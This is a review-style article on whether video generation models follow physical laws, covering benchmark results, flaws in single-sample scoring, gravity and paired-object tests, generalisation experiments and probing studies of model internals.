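Benchmark scores should be dated because a model's results can change over time, as Sora 2's did. It scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in a single run in October 2025, soon after its release. With the same prompts, it scored 13.5 in December and averaged 12.7 in April 2026. The audit confirms this drop but does not explain it. Better prompts doubled the April score, largely because they stopped the camera from moving.

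Scores have since risen but remain below half the maximum. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5 for a model trained on physics-focused captions and robot actions, the highest score among 17 models in a comparison from 16 September 2026. A fine-tuned version of Cosmos3-Nano in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) scored 43.6.

### How a blurred video can win

The audit kept the basic design, which compares one generated video with one recording. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows that this design can give a worse model a higher score. The paper starts from the finding that some generators score higher on Physics-IQ after two denoising steps than after fifty, although in the two-step videos moving objects are blurred and motion stops too early.

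Both training on squared error and scoring by it reward predicting an average of the possible futures. Suppose a ball on a ridge can roll to position −1 or +1 with equal probability. A faithful generator produces each outcome half the time. Its squared error is 0 when it matches the recording and 4 when it doesn't, for an average of 2. A generator that always draws a smudge at 0 has an error of 1 every time, so it scores better even though the ball never ends up there.

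Li and Wang split the expected score into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(X,y) = K(Q,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,d(X,X')$$

Here $y$ is the recording, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent videos that the model generates from the same starting frame, and $d$ is the distance between two videos. $Q$ is the model's range of possible videos, and $K$ measures how well that range fits the recording. The last term depends only on how much the model's videos differ. A model can therefore improve its score by generating less varied videos, even if $K$ gets worse.

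Li and Wang's corrected score, Kernel Physics-IQ, estimates the last term from a second sample and subtracts it. With squared error, the two generators in the example then tie at 1, so they also replaced squared error with its square root. This gives the faithful generator an error of 0.5, while the smudge still has 1.

The measures of moving regions are flawed in a different way, because they reward stillness. Physics-IQ gives full marks to a frame in which nothing moves in either the real or the generated video. If a model's predicted moving region would overlap the real one by only 30%, keeping everything still gives a higher expected score unless the probability that something moves is at least 77%.

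Li and Wang tested five generators. Cutting CogVideoX's steps from 50 to 2 raised its official score from 0.301 to 0.356 but lowered its corrected score from 0.737 to 0.607. The other four models' corrected scores also fell, while their official scores did not clearly fall. These results are for the original scoring, but Physics-IQ Verified also compares each video with a single recording, so small differences on its leaderboard could have the same cause.

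### Gravity that looks like the Moon's

Researchers have studied gravity more directly than any other physical constant in generated video. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, measured how far falling balls travel between frames. In most models, the spacing resembled that of a fall on the Moon, where $g$ is 1.6 m/s², or on Mars, where it is 3.7 m/s².

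Slow motion could also make gravity look too weak. Playing a clip at half speed doubles every fall time, and because the formula for gravity divides by the square of the time, the apparent gravity drops to a quarter, from 9.8 to about 2.5 m/s². A generator whose objects fall as if on the Moon might therefore have learned Earth's gravity but set the wrong playback speed.

To separate these explanations, the same study had models generate videos of two balls dropped from different heights. Until the lower ball lands, both should fall the same distance in the same time, at any playback speed and under any gravity. In the study's example, the higher ball travelled a much shorter distance than the lower one. Slow motion cannot explain this, because it would slow both balls equally.

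A small add-on to the 5-billion-parameter Wan model, trained on just 100 examples, reduced the fault. It brought the higher ball to the expected position and made the balls fall more as they would on Earth. This is a good result for dropped balls, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about gravity in other settings.

### Principia's tests with pairs of objects

Principia extends the two-ball test to eight phenomena. Thozhiyoor and colleagues filmed pairs of objects under tightly controlled conditions, for example by using mechanical guides to release two blocks at the same time. They used 401 real scenes and edited the backgrounds and lighting of some to make 529. Each generator receives a scene's first frame and a description, and software tracks the objects in the resulting video.

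For most phenomena, the law gives two quantities, $F_1$ and $F_2$, that should be equal. The score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

The score equals 1 when the relation holds exactly and falls towards 0 as the two quantities differ more. For falling balls, the ratio of the drop heights should equal the square of the ratio of the fall times. In the invented clip, the heights have a ratio of 4, so the times should have a ratio of 2. The generated times have a ratio of 1.4, and its square is 1.96, so the score is $1 - 2.04/5.96$, or about 0.66. The score also depends on which quantities are compared. Comparing the times directly, 1.4 against 2, would give the same clip 0.82.

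For projectiles and momentum the score is simpler. It is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

| Phenomenon | What should happen | Real footage | Best generator | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Blocks of different mass slide down together | 0.96 | 0.85 (Omni) | 0.08 |
| Rotational inertia | A solid cylinder beats a hollow one by a set ratio | 0.94 | 0.78 (Omni) | 0.04 |
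| Pendulum | Period grows with the square root of length | 0.90 | 0.55 (Omni) | 0.21 |
| Gravity | Height ratio equals squared time ratio | 0.93 | 0.54 (Wan2.2-14B) | 0.22 |
| Restitution | Both balls bounce to the same share of their drop height | 0.98 | 0.50 (Wan2.2-14B) | 0.16 |
| Spring | Stretch grows in proportion to mass | 0.88 | 0.38 (Veo 3.1) | 0.07 |
| Projectile | The ball released higher lands farther away | 1.00 | 0.25 (Veo 3.1) | 0.00 |
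| Momentum | A faster ball pushes a block farther, and a heavier block moves less | 1.00 | 0.07 (Cosmos-2.5-2B) | 0.00 |

Wan2.2-14B had the highest overall mean, 0.419, followed by Google's Gemini Omni Flash (Omni in the table) at 0.409 and Veo 3.1 at 0.379. The smaller Wan model and the two Cosmos models scored between 0.148 and 0.205. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, so visual quality was a poor guide to a model's physics score.

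A low mean here can come from wrong ratios, from many videos with no usable motion, or from both. The main text describes filtering out videos without basically correct motion, such as those where a dropped object doesn't go down, but according to the appendix they stay in the average with a score of 0. The cut-off is strict, as objects must move in the expected direction in about 90% of the frames where they move noticeably. Some Cosmos videos showed blocks that never slid and balls that hovered. If every video had been scored normally, an overall mean of 0.42 would imply that the two quantities typically differed by a factor of nearly four.

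A generator that moved both blocks by random amounts would put the two distances in the right order about half the time, but no generator scored above 0.08 on momentum. Most of the videos probably failed in some way other than reversing the order. In one Cosmos clip the balls jumped onto the blocks instead of pushing them, and in one Veo clip both blocks moved exactly the same distance.

Camera movement is unlikely to explain the low scores. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues added artificial panning and zooming to their real footage, the results for seven phenomena barely changed. However, a 10% sideways pan lowered the score for projectiles from 1.00 to 0.42.

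#### Larger models and models as judges

The larger versions of Wan2.2 and Cosmos-2.5 scored higher overall than the smaller ones in results from Thozhiyoor and colleagues, who nonetheless conclude that making a network larger does not improve its physical consistency. Wan2.2's overall mean doubled from 0.205 to 0.419 between the 5-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, and Cosmos-2.5's rose from 0.148 to 0.199 between 2 billion and 14 billion. Wan improved on seven phenomena and Cosmos on five.

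The gains were uneven. In both families, the larger model scored slightly lower on momentum. The larger Cosmos model also scored lower on restitution (0.18, against 0.27 for the smaller one) and marginally lower on gravity. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The difference between families was also large, with Wan2.2-14B scoring more than twice as high as the Cosmos model of the same nominal size.

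The benchmark also tests whether vision-language models can detect violations. The models gave pass or fail verdicts on real clips and on simulated ones, some of which broke the relevant law. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 66% correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55%, Qwen-4B 54% and Qwen-32B 50%, so the larger model did worse in both families. Gemini 3 Flash was good at springs (90%) and friction (84%) but below chance on rotational inertia (47%), where the correct difference in arrival time is small. All four models predate the strongest models of December 2026, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a general verdict from such a model to score generated physics.

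### Where the reasoning breaks down

A wrong trajectory doesn't reveal its own cause. The model may have misread the scene, lacked the relevant law, or failed to apply it from frame to frame. *Apple-π* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities with 400 mechanics scenes, of which 243 are simulated and the rest real. The first frame shows quantities such as mass and initial speed next to the objects they describe. The model then completes tasks at three stages:

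1. In perception, it reproduces the numbers or isolates the relevant objects.
2. In formulation, it picks the right formula from four options and fills in the values, or draws the scene as it should look at a given later moment.
3. In deduction, it generates the whole motion, which the test compares with the trajectory that the law predicts.

Because the frame states the physical quantities, there is much less doubt about the correct outcome than in Physics-IQ.

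| Model | Numbers | Objects | Formula | Later moment | Full motion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.473 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.373 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.313 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.704 |

Seedance 2.0 was the best of five video models. The average score across all five fell from 0.47 for perception to 0.23 for formulation and 0.20 for deduction. GPT Image 2, which produces still images, did much better overall, but its task was easier in one respect, because it could show the full motion by drawing only a few key moments. Even so, it scored only 0.41 on that part.

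Scores decline from stage to stage, but they are only roughly comparable because the stages use different measures. Some of the tasks also depend on skills unrelated to physics. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan trained on visual reasoning tasks, copied numbers almost perfectly but scored close to zero on formulas. The low formula score could mean that the model hasn't learned the laws, or that it can't write a legible equation in a video.

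In one failure, a model kept the arrow marking an object's initial velocity intact in the picture but did not use it, and moved the object in the wrong direction. Putting the numbers from the picture in the text prompt changed Veo 3.1's scores very little, so reading them was not its main obstacle.

Some models scored lower when a scene involved more than one physical law. Seedance 2.0 scored between 0.45 and 0.51 on scenes governed by one law but 0.39 on scenes that chained several, such as a ramp launching a ball into the air.

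### Scores for newer generators

Tests from October and November 2026 include Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, two commercial generators that Principia and Apple-π did not cover. Gao and colleagues tested eight generators on 40 controlled experiments and measured the results in 1,280 videos. Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9 and then Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super.

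| Experiment | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Cosmos3-Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of different mass sliding | 66.0 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Pendulums of different mass | 80.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Pendulums of different length | 66.2 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Projectile motion | 29.1 | 39.0 | 17.3 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| All 40 experiments | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

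The free-fall scores, though low, still overstate how realistically the balls fell, because up to 15 points of each total are for visual consistency. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, which guarantees at least 12 points, so about half of Seedance's 29.5 points came from showing a steady, recognisable ball rather than from how it fell. The measuring software does not seem to be the main cause of the low scores, since it gave an average of 97.5 to animations that Gao and colleagues had drawn to obey the laws, although generated videos are harder to track than clean animations.

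*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with different methods. From text prompts, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 for following the instructions but 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, the highest mechanics score among six generators. MiniMax H3 scored 88.0 and 25.3. Chen and colleagues set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 is a poor measure of the absolute size of the errors.

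Cui and colleagues use a more readable score, which is the measured ratio divided by the predicted one, or the reverse if that is smaller. A score of 0.5 means a factor-of-two error. The invented clip, with fall times in a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2, would score 0.70. Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3 averaged 0.76 across six areas of physics on tests that followed a single object over time, and 0.67 on tests that compared two objects. These scores are a real improvement on those of the older open models in the study, and they suggest typical errors of roughly a third to a half.

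Cui and colleagues also correct some measurements for perspective, while the other pairwise tests mostly rely on the choice of camera angle. If a ball drifts away from the camera while falling, a true ratio of 4 can look like 3.67.

### Two objects that behave too much alike

The lower scores for pairs have a specific pattern. Cui and colleagues measured how much of the predicted difference between two objects survives in the video:

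$$G = \frac{|\log R_{\text{observed}}|}{|\log R_{\text{predicted}}|}$$

$R$ is the ratio between the two objects' responses, such as their fall times. A $G$ of 1 means the video shows the full difference that physics requires, and 0 means both objects respond identically. The invented clip has a $G$ of 0.49. Differences were too small in 74% of Seedance 2.5's videos and 77% of MiniMax H3's, with median $G$ values of 0.33 and 0.17. If one ball should take twice as long to fall as another, a $G$ of 0.33 means it takes only 1.26 times as long, and a $G$ of 0.17 means 1.12 times.

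This tendency can inflate scores on tests where there should be no difference in motion. Blocks of different mass should slide down a ramp together, so a generator that ignores mass gets full marks. Ignoring rotational inertia lowers the score only slightly. A solid cylinder should roll down in about 13% less time than a thin hollow one, but a generator that rolled them down side by side would still score 0.93 on Principia. Gemini Omni Flash and Wan2.2-14B both scored highest on these two phenomena. Gao and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, since their highest scores in the table above are for sliding blocks and pendulums whose mass should make no difference.

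The generators did badly when a block hung from a spring or was hit by a ball, both cases where mass matters. The best spring score on Principia was 0.38. In sample clips from both Wan models, a large block and a small one stretched identical springs by similar amounts, although the prompt specified different masses and the larger block was plainly visible in the first frame.

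## Do video models learn physical laws or only how motion looks?

A video model could produce a correct swing or fall by applying a learned rule that links one moment to the next, or by imitating similar clips from its training data. Both methods give the same video in a familiar scene, so researchers test models in unfamiliar ones. In 2024, models trained from scratch on simulated balls failed this test and imitated the nearest training example. In November 2026, larger pretrained models did much better with a lamp swinging from a shaking ceiling, but only after further training on thousands of videos of such lamps. Researchers find plenty of physical information inside the networks but much less evidence that the models use it.

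### Imitating the nearest example

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch so no earlier footage could influence the result. The training videos came from a simple two-dimensional simulator and showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a thrown ball falling. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the error in the balls' velocities.

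Inside the range of speeds and sizes covered in training, bigger models and more data reduced error. For the ball moving at constant speed, the smallest model had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. A model with 310 million parameters reached 0.012 after 3 million videos, close to the 0.010 that the measuring software gives on perfect footage. Outside the training range, the larger model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data made no consistent difference there. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos.

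Further experiments suggested that the models imitated similar training examples instead of applying a rule. They could fill in narrow gaps between examples but not extend beyond them. One model trained only on fast balls, moving left or right. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and go left, probably because its closest match was a clip of a ball moving left. Another model trained on very slow and very fast balls, with nothing in between. Given a ball of medium speed, it tended to change the ball's speed towards one it had trained on. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the training speeds, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

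Pairwise tests also showed that the models matched new inputs to training examples by colour first, then by size, velocity and shape. In one test, a model trained on red balls and blue squares was given frames of a blue ball. In all 1,400 cases, it turned the ball into a blue square immediately after those frames. Colour has no effect on how a ball moves, so a model that matches by colour first is not selecting examples based on their physics.

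Scaling did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complicated simulator, a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight kinds, fell and hit one another. When the training videos covered 6 of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67% of the generated videos of unseen combinations to be physically abnormal. This dropped to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The total number of training videos also rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data. A smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations did worse, with 24% of its videos judged abnormal.

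These were small models in toy scenes, and the test has been difficult to repeat on commercial-scale generators. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried to test whether released generators also fall back on familiar cases by requesting videos across a range of values of one physical quantity, but the results often could not be measured. Of 110 attempts to get LTX-Video to draw a pendulum outside the normal range, one passed the checks. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a model that predicts video from actions such as pushing and pouring. Its errors also rose in unfamiliar settings, especially with cloth, and the paper concludes that such models still rely heavily on appearance statistics.

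Failure outside the training range may depend partly on how a model generates its frames. *ViDecide* (2026) trained video models to solve puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and then tested them on larger puzzles than any in training. Models that generated one frame after another solved 32% to 51% of these, while a model that generated all frames together solved almost none. The models in Kang and colleagues' study also processed all frames together, so their design may have contributed to their failure. But following discrete puzzle rules on a larger board is a different skill from estimating an unfamiliar speed.

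### A lamp on a shaking ceiling

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies pretrained image-to-video models to a problem with a precise answer. The model has to show how a lamp hanging from a ceiling swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Engineers call this a forced response because an outside force drives the motion, while the lamp's own dynamics shape it.

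The training set had 5,206 simulated videos, each showing one lamp from the side against a black background. Li and colleagues froze the original weights of six models and trained small add-ons, using the ordinary flow-matching objective with no term for gravity, energy or pendulums. Each model received the first frame, the ceiling's movement and two numbers describing the lamp's length. It then generated 12 seconds of video, two seconds at a time, starting each segment from the last two seconds of its own output.

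The correct motion follows from one equation for the lamp's angle $\theta$:

$$\ddot{\theta} = -\omega_n^2\sin\theta - \frac{\ddot{u}}{L}\cos\theta - 2\zeta\omega_n\dot{\theta}$$

Here $\ddot{u}$ is the acceleration of the ceiling, $L$ is the effective length of the pendulum, $\omega_n$ is its natural frequency for small swings and $\zeta$ describes a little damping. The dots stand for rates of change over time. Li and colleagues tested three consequences, each of which requires a more complete version of the equation:

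- **Resonance.** In small swings $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$, which makes the equation linear. The lamp should swing most when the ceiling shakes at close to the lamp's natural frequency.
- **The arc.** The rod is rigid, so the lamp has to rise by the right amount at both ends of each swing.
- **Softening.** In wide swings $\sin\theta$ is noticeably smaller than $\theta$. Gravity then pulls the lamp back less strongly than the linear equation predicts, and each swing takes longer.

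The size of the softening follows from the formula for a pendulum's period:

$$T = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

$T_n$ is the period of very small swings and $\theta_0$ is the widest angle, in radians. The second term adds 0.2% to the period at 10° and 6.9% at 60°. With the remaining terms included, the period at 60° is 7.1% longer than at 10°. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.15 seconds per swing at 60° and 2.01 seconds at 10°, a difference of three or four video frames.

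This small difference is a strong test because a model that had learned only the usual rhythm of a swinging lamp would show no lengthening. A model that never learned the softening could also have scored almost as well in training, since softening accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and most of that came from the 1% of windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°.

To measure softening, Li and colleagues kept the ceiling still and released the lamp from different angles, so that no outside shaking could set the rhythm. Given two seconds of correct swinging, five of the six models lengthened the period at both 45° and 60°. Their median lengthening was between 0.60 and 1.32 times the true amount, where 0 means a linear pendulum and 1 is exact. The models do not seem to have simply copied the period from the two-second clip, because this ratio fell by only 0.02 to 0.20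 when Li and colleagues replaced the clip with a linear swing ending in the same position.

| Model | Mean sideways error | Resonance | Arc | Softening, given 2 s of video | Softening, given one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 18.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | In 3 of 4 seeds |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 22.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helios | 24.3 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 24.9 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
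| Kandinsky | 25.7 mm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 62.0 mm | Yes | No | No | No |

To get a "yes" for the arc or for softening, a model's typical result only had to be closer to the correct value than to the value from the simpler version of the equation. SANA, for instance, reproduced the softening at 45° but not at 60°.

In another test, Li and colleagues changed the earthquake halfway through the video by halving the shaking, switching it to a different record or stopping it. No training video included such a change. Wan accurately followed 60 of the 63 edited versions, and SANA followed 27. A model that was replaying memorised videos would not be expected to respond to the edits.

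### Law, state and propagation

To predict how a lamp swings, a model needs the law that determines how position and velocity change from one moment to the next, and the lamp's state, which is its current position and velocity. It must also carry the state forward accurately through the video, which is called propagation. Any of the three can fail while the others work, but an ordinary accuracy score combines them.

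Hunyuan's model could reproduce the law but had trouble inferring the lamp's initial state from a single picture. Given one picture of the lamp at 60°, it left the lamp frozen at that angle. Given two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position, it kept the lamp swinging, with the longer period that a wide swing should have. A still image shows position but not velocity, so the model has to treat the lamp as momentarily at rest in a position where no training video began. Only Wan started the swing from a still image at 60° well enough to show the longer period, and only in three of four random seeds. All six models nearly always swung the lamp when they started from a picture of it at 10° or 20°, closer to its starting position in training.

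A model also needs the lamp's natural period, and the models did better on this. They could get it from the lamp's visible length or from the length given as a number. When Li and colleagues changed only the number, enough to alter the natural period by 17%, the natural period implied by the swing in Wan's videos changed by a median of 0.31%. When a scene had two or three lamps of different lengths, each swung at its own period, although the models received only one set of numbers.

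Errors in propagation built up from window to window. Each new window depends on the two seconds before it, so a lamp that is slightly late at the end of one window starts the next one late. When Li and colleagues supplied the true preceding frames instead of the model's own, the sideways error after the first two seconds fell by 61% to 76%. When they froze the true frames into a still image, which kept the lamp's position and appearance but removed its motion, the error became about ten times as large, so the models were relying on the motion in those frames. A similar weakness might explain why *Apple-π* found lower scores when motion passes from one physical law to another, since the second stage starts from the position and velocity that the first produced.

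Li and colleagues also found a failure that better information about the state did not fix. They trained a version of Wan on videos of a block that rocks from side to side and hits the floor. A real block turns more slowly after each impact. In the generated videos, the drop in speed was only 31% of the correct size, and it stayed below half even when the model was given the true preceding frames. Compressing and decompressing the real videos preserved the drop, so the error came from the generator. An impact lasts only an instant, whereas softening affects every wide swing, so training provides less signal about impacts.

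### Why the lamp result differs from the 2024 study

The lamp experiment gives some direct evidence against nearest-case imitation. The training lamps had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the test included lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. If the models had imitated the nearest training lamp, the lengths implied by their swings would have been wrong by 14% to 17%. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, and the swings from three other models also implied lengths outside the training range, in the correct direction, in nearly every case.

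Pretraining on a wide range of footage, which Kang and colleagues' models lacked, seems to have made much of the difference. Li and colleagues also trained two models on the same lamp videos without pretraining. These models had only about half of Wan's error on ordinary test cases, and they reproduced the softening after two seconds of video. But they went beyond the range of training lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, compared with all 36 for Wan. Shown a scene with three lamps, they merged everything into one lamp in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training video. The lamp videos alone could teach softening, but extending it to new scenes took pretraining.

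Wan could also animate a photograph of a real lamp, although its lamp training had used only simulated pictures. The timing of the swing implied a pendulum length of 1.44 to 1.63 metres, which overlaps the 1.41 to 1.57 metres estimated from the photograph's geometry.

Li and colleagues have shown that these video generators can learn the pendulum's behaviour from suitable videos, with no equation in the training objective. The experiment does not show that they learn pendulum physics from general footage. Before the extra training, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't keep the object's shape. The scenes were also extremely simple, with a fixed side view and a ceiling whose movement the model received in full. Wide swings were rare in training but not absent, so the softening test after two seconds of video is less demanding than the 2024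 study's tests outside the training range.

They also count a law as learned if the video obeys it in unseen cases, whatever happens inside the model. Studying the model's internals takes different methods.

### What probes find in video encoders

A probe is a small model that researchers train on a frozen network's activations. If a simple probe can classify clips as physically possible or impossible using one layer's activations, that layer must contain information related to the distinction.

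*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* applied linear probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2, using clips from IntPhys. Probe accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined again towards the output. The paper calls the depth where accuracy rises the "Physics Emergence Zone". This zone appeared at about the same relative depth in all three sizes of the model.

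The direction of a moving ball became readable at the same depth, while its speed was readable earlier. V-JEPA 2 appears to detect impossible motion without reusing this direction information, whereas a conventional physics engine would store the direction once and use it for every later calculation. The patterns of activity that revealed direction overlapped with those that revealed impossible events by only 7% to 13%, no more than random patterns would. The paper concludes that the network builds separate information for separate tasks instead of a compact set of physical variables.

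A probe may also pick out impossible clips without using any physics. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, tried to detect violations with networks that had trained only on still images. Their method has three steps:

1. An image network turns each frame into a list of numbers $z_t$, which is a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. The points for successive frames form a path, and the step from one frame to the next is $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$.
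3. A simple formula measures how irregular the path is, for example by how much the angle between $v_t$ and $v_{t+1}$ varies. In each pair of videos, the one with the more irregular path counts as impossible.

A ball that rolls normally gives a fairly smooth path, while one that suddenly vanishes causes a jump. Combining four image networks in this way identified the impossible video in 98.3% of pairs from LikePhys and 93.3% from IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 had been close to chance. The IntPhys 2 result is surprising because each scene comes in four versions that should make a score based only on sudden changes fail. Internò and colleagues chose the layers and formulas using separate LikePhys videos, which may have helped more on LikePhys than on IntPhys 2.

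They explicitly do not claim that the image networks represent physics, and one of their own comparisons supports that caution. While objects were hidden behind a screen, a brain signal that tracks how many objects people remember stayed high, but the image network's score fell almost to zero. The network responded to what was visible and kept no record of what was behind the screen. Such a score can still be useful. Using it to pick the best of several generated videos raised the generator MAGI-1 from 50.0 to 64.5 on Physics-IQ. Both figures are above the 45.5 that *StrucPhysVideo* reported as the best of 17 models, so the test setups probably differed.

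### Comparing training methods with different probes

Probe results also depend on the type of probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict latent representations, models that reconstruct hidden pixels, and the video generator LTX-Video. They tested them on IntPhys 2 and on Minimal Video Pairs, which has more natural videos. An IntPhys 2 scene counted as correct only if both possible clips scored as more plausible than both impossible ones, which would happen in about 17% of scenes with random scores. Minimal Video Pairs required correct answers on both videos in a pair, which would happen 25% of the time with random guessing.

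The linear probe received an average over the whole clip. The attention probe received the full sequence and could compare different moments.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | Video pairs, linear | Video pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
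| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

LTX-Video ranked first on the video pairs and second on IntPhys 2 with the linear probe, but last on both with the attention probe. The same switch moved VideoMAE from last to first on IntPhys 2. Some of these differences are within the variation between training runs, which was nearly 12 points for V-JEPA 2's attention probe on IntPhys 2. The models also differ in size and training data. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that one training method is simply better for physics, and Punzo and colleagues conclude much the same.

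### Do generators contain more physics than their videos show?

In June, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that a video generator can hold correct physical information and still produce a physically wrong video. They took existing videos of possible and impossible events and ran the generation process backwards, from the finished clip towards noise, while recording the model's activations. A linear probe on the activations of the smallest Wan model judged whether single clips were possible with an average accuracy of 81% across IntPhys and InfLevel. The same kind of probe reached 71% on a version of V-JEPA 2, and only 50% on the compressed video that goes into the generator. They concluded that the generator builds the physical signal itself, and that such models "know more than they show".

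Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for specific physical quantities rather than only whether an event was possible or impossible. They added noise to simulated videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls, passed them through Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, and trained linear probes to estimate speed, direction, momentum and gravity. Gravity is a good test because it can't be determined from a single picture. A probe on the activations for one compressed frame, which covers a few frames of the video, explained 41% to 81% of the variation in gravity, compared with only 7% to 12% for a probe on the compressed frame itself.

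The information was concentrated in the part of the network's grid where the ball was. Reading only the 1% to 2% of the grid around the ball worked better than reading all of it. For Wan and CogVideoX, most of these probes still worked when a soda can replaced the ball or the scene contained more balls, after the probes' scale was adjusted using a small sample of the new videos. Open-Sora's probes transferred poorly, although they had worked well on most quantities in the original scenes.

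*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, November 2026) questions whether comparisons like these reveal hidden knowledge. At every step, a diffusion model computes an estimate of the finished result from its activations and the noisy input. If a linear probe does better on the activations than on the estimate, the estimate could still contain the same information in a form that the probe can't read. The compressed video at the input could also contain that information, in which case the model would only have made it readable to the probe.

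Ghorbani checked this with models that generate human movement as moving skeletons, because the balance of a skeleton follows exactly from the positions of its joints. The task was to predict the balance of the finished movement when the model was a fifth of the way through generating it. The results below are the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect:

| How balance was predicted | Score |
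|---|---|
| Calculated directly from the model's current estimate | 0.78 |
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 0.85 |
| Best tuned probe on the activations | 0.86 |
| Best tuned probe on the current estimate | 0.89 |
| Best tuned probe on both | 0.89 |

With an equally flexible probe for each, the estimate does slightly better than the activations, and adding the activations gains nothing, even though the first two rows seem to show that the activations hold information the estimate lacks. In one clear exception, the activations of one type of model early in generation improved predictions of a jumping body's falling speed by about 0.08, but this advantage faded as generation went on.

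Ghorbani also re-examined the compressed video from Wan 2.1, on which Esmati and colleagues' linear probe had performed at chance. Ghorbani first used a fixed calculation to measure how much each small region changed from frame to frame. A linear probe could then pick out the impossible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs, so the information was already in the input. The 78% isn't directly comparable with Esmati and colleagues' 81%, because choosing between two matched clips is easier than judging one clip alone. Wan may well make the information easier to use, but that is a weaker claim than saying that Wan creates it.

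The same objection could apply to the gravity result, since Kneifl and colleagues also used linear probes on the input. Like Esmati and colleagues, they worked with existing videos, not videos the models had generated wrongly. Neither group observed a model with the right value for gravity in its activations while generating a ball that fell at the wrong rate.

### Testing whether a model uses the information

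A network can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. For example, a probe trained on V-JEPA 2's encoder could detect whether a closed box held a ball, while the ball had little effect on the model's predictions. To test whether a network uses information, researchers have to change something inside the network and see how its behaviour changes.

Only in the zone where physical information appears, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* stopped some of V-JEPA 2's attention from comparing moments close together in time. A probe's accuracy on IntPhys then fell from 78% to 52%, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 34% to 30%. This ties the physical information to a specific mechanism. But both IntPhys scores came from a probe, so the test doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 relies on the information when it predicts.

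Adding noise to one block of layers at a time comes closer to testing behaviour, because the model then generates a complete video. Esmati and colleagues did this with Wan and found that noise in the early blocks, especially blocks 3 to 5, reduced plausibility most, although their probes had worked best at block 22. The block where information is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily the one where it matters most. However, noise damages everything in a block, and the plausibility scores came from the same probes.

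A more selective method, amnesic probing, erases one piece of information while leaving the rest as intact as possible. If the model's behaviour stays the same, it wasn't using that information, at least not in the form that was erased. Ghorbani describes but does not apply this method, so the movement study does not show what information those models use.

Steering means replacing one value with another and checking whether the output changes to match. V-JEPA 2 does not generate video, so the result again had to be decoded with a probe. Shifting the activations along a single direction left the decoded direction of motion more than 80° from the target, while shifting them along all the relevant directions brought it within half a degree.

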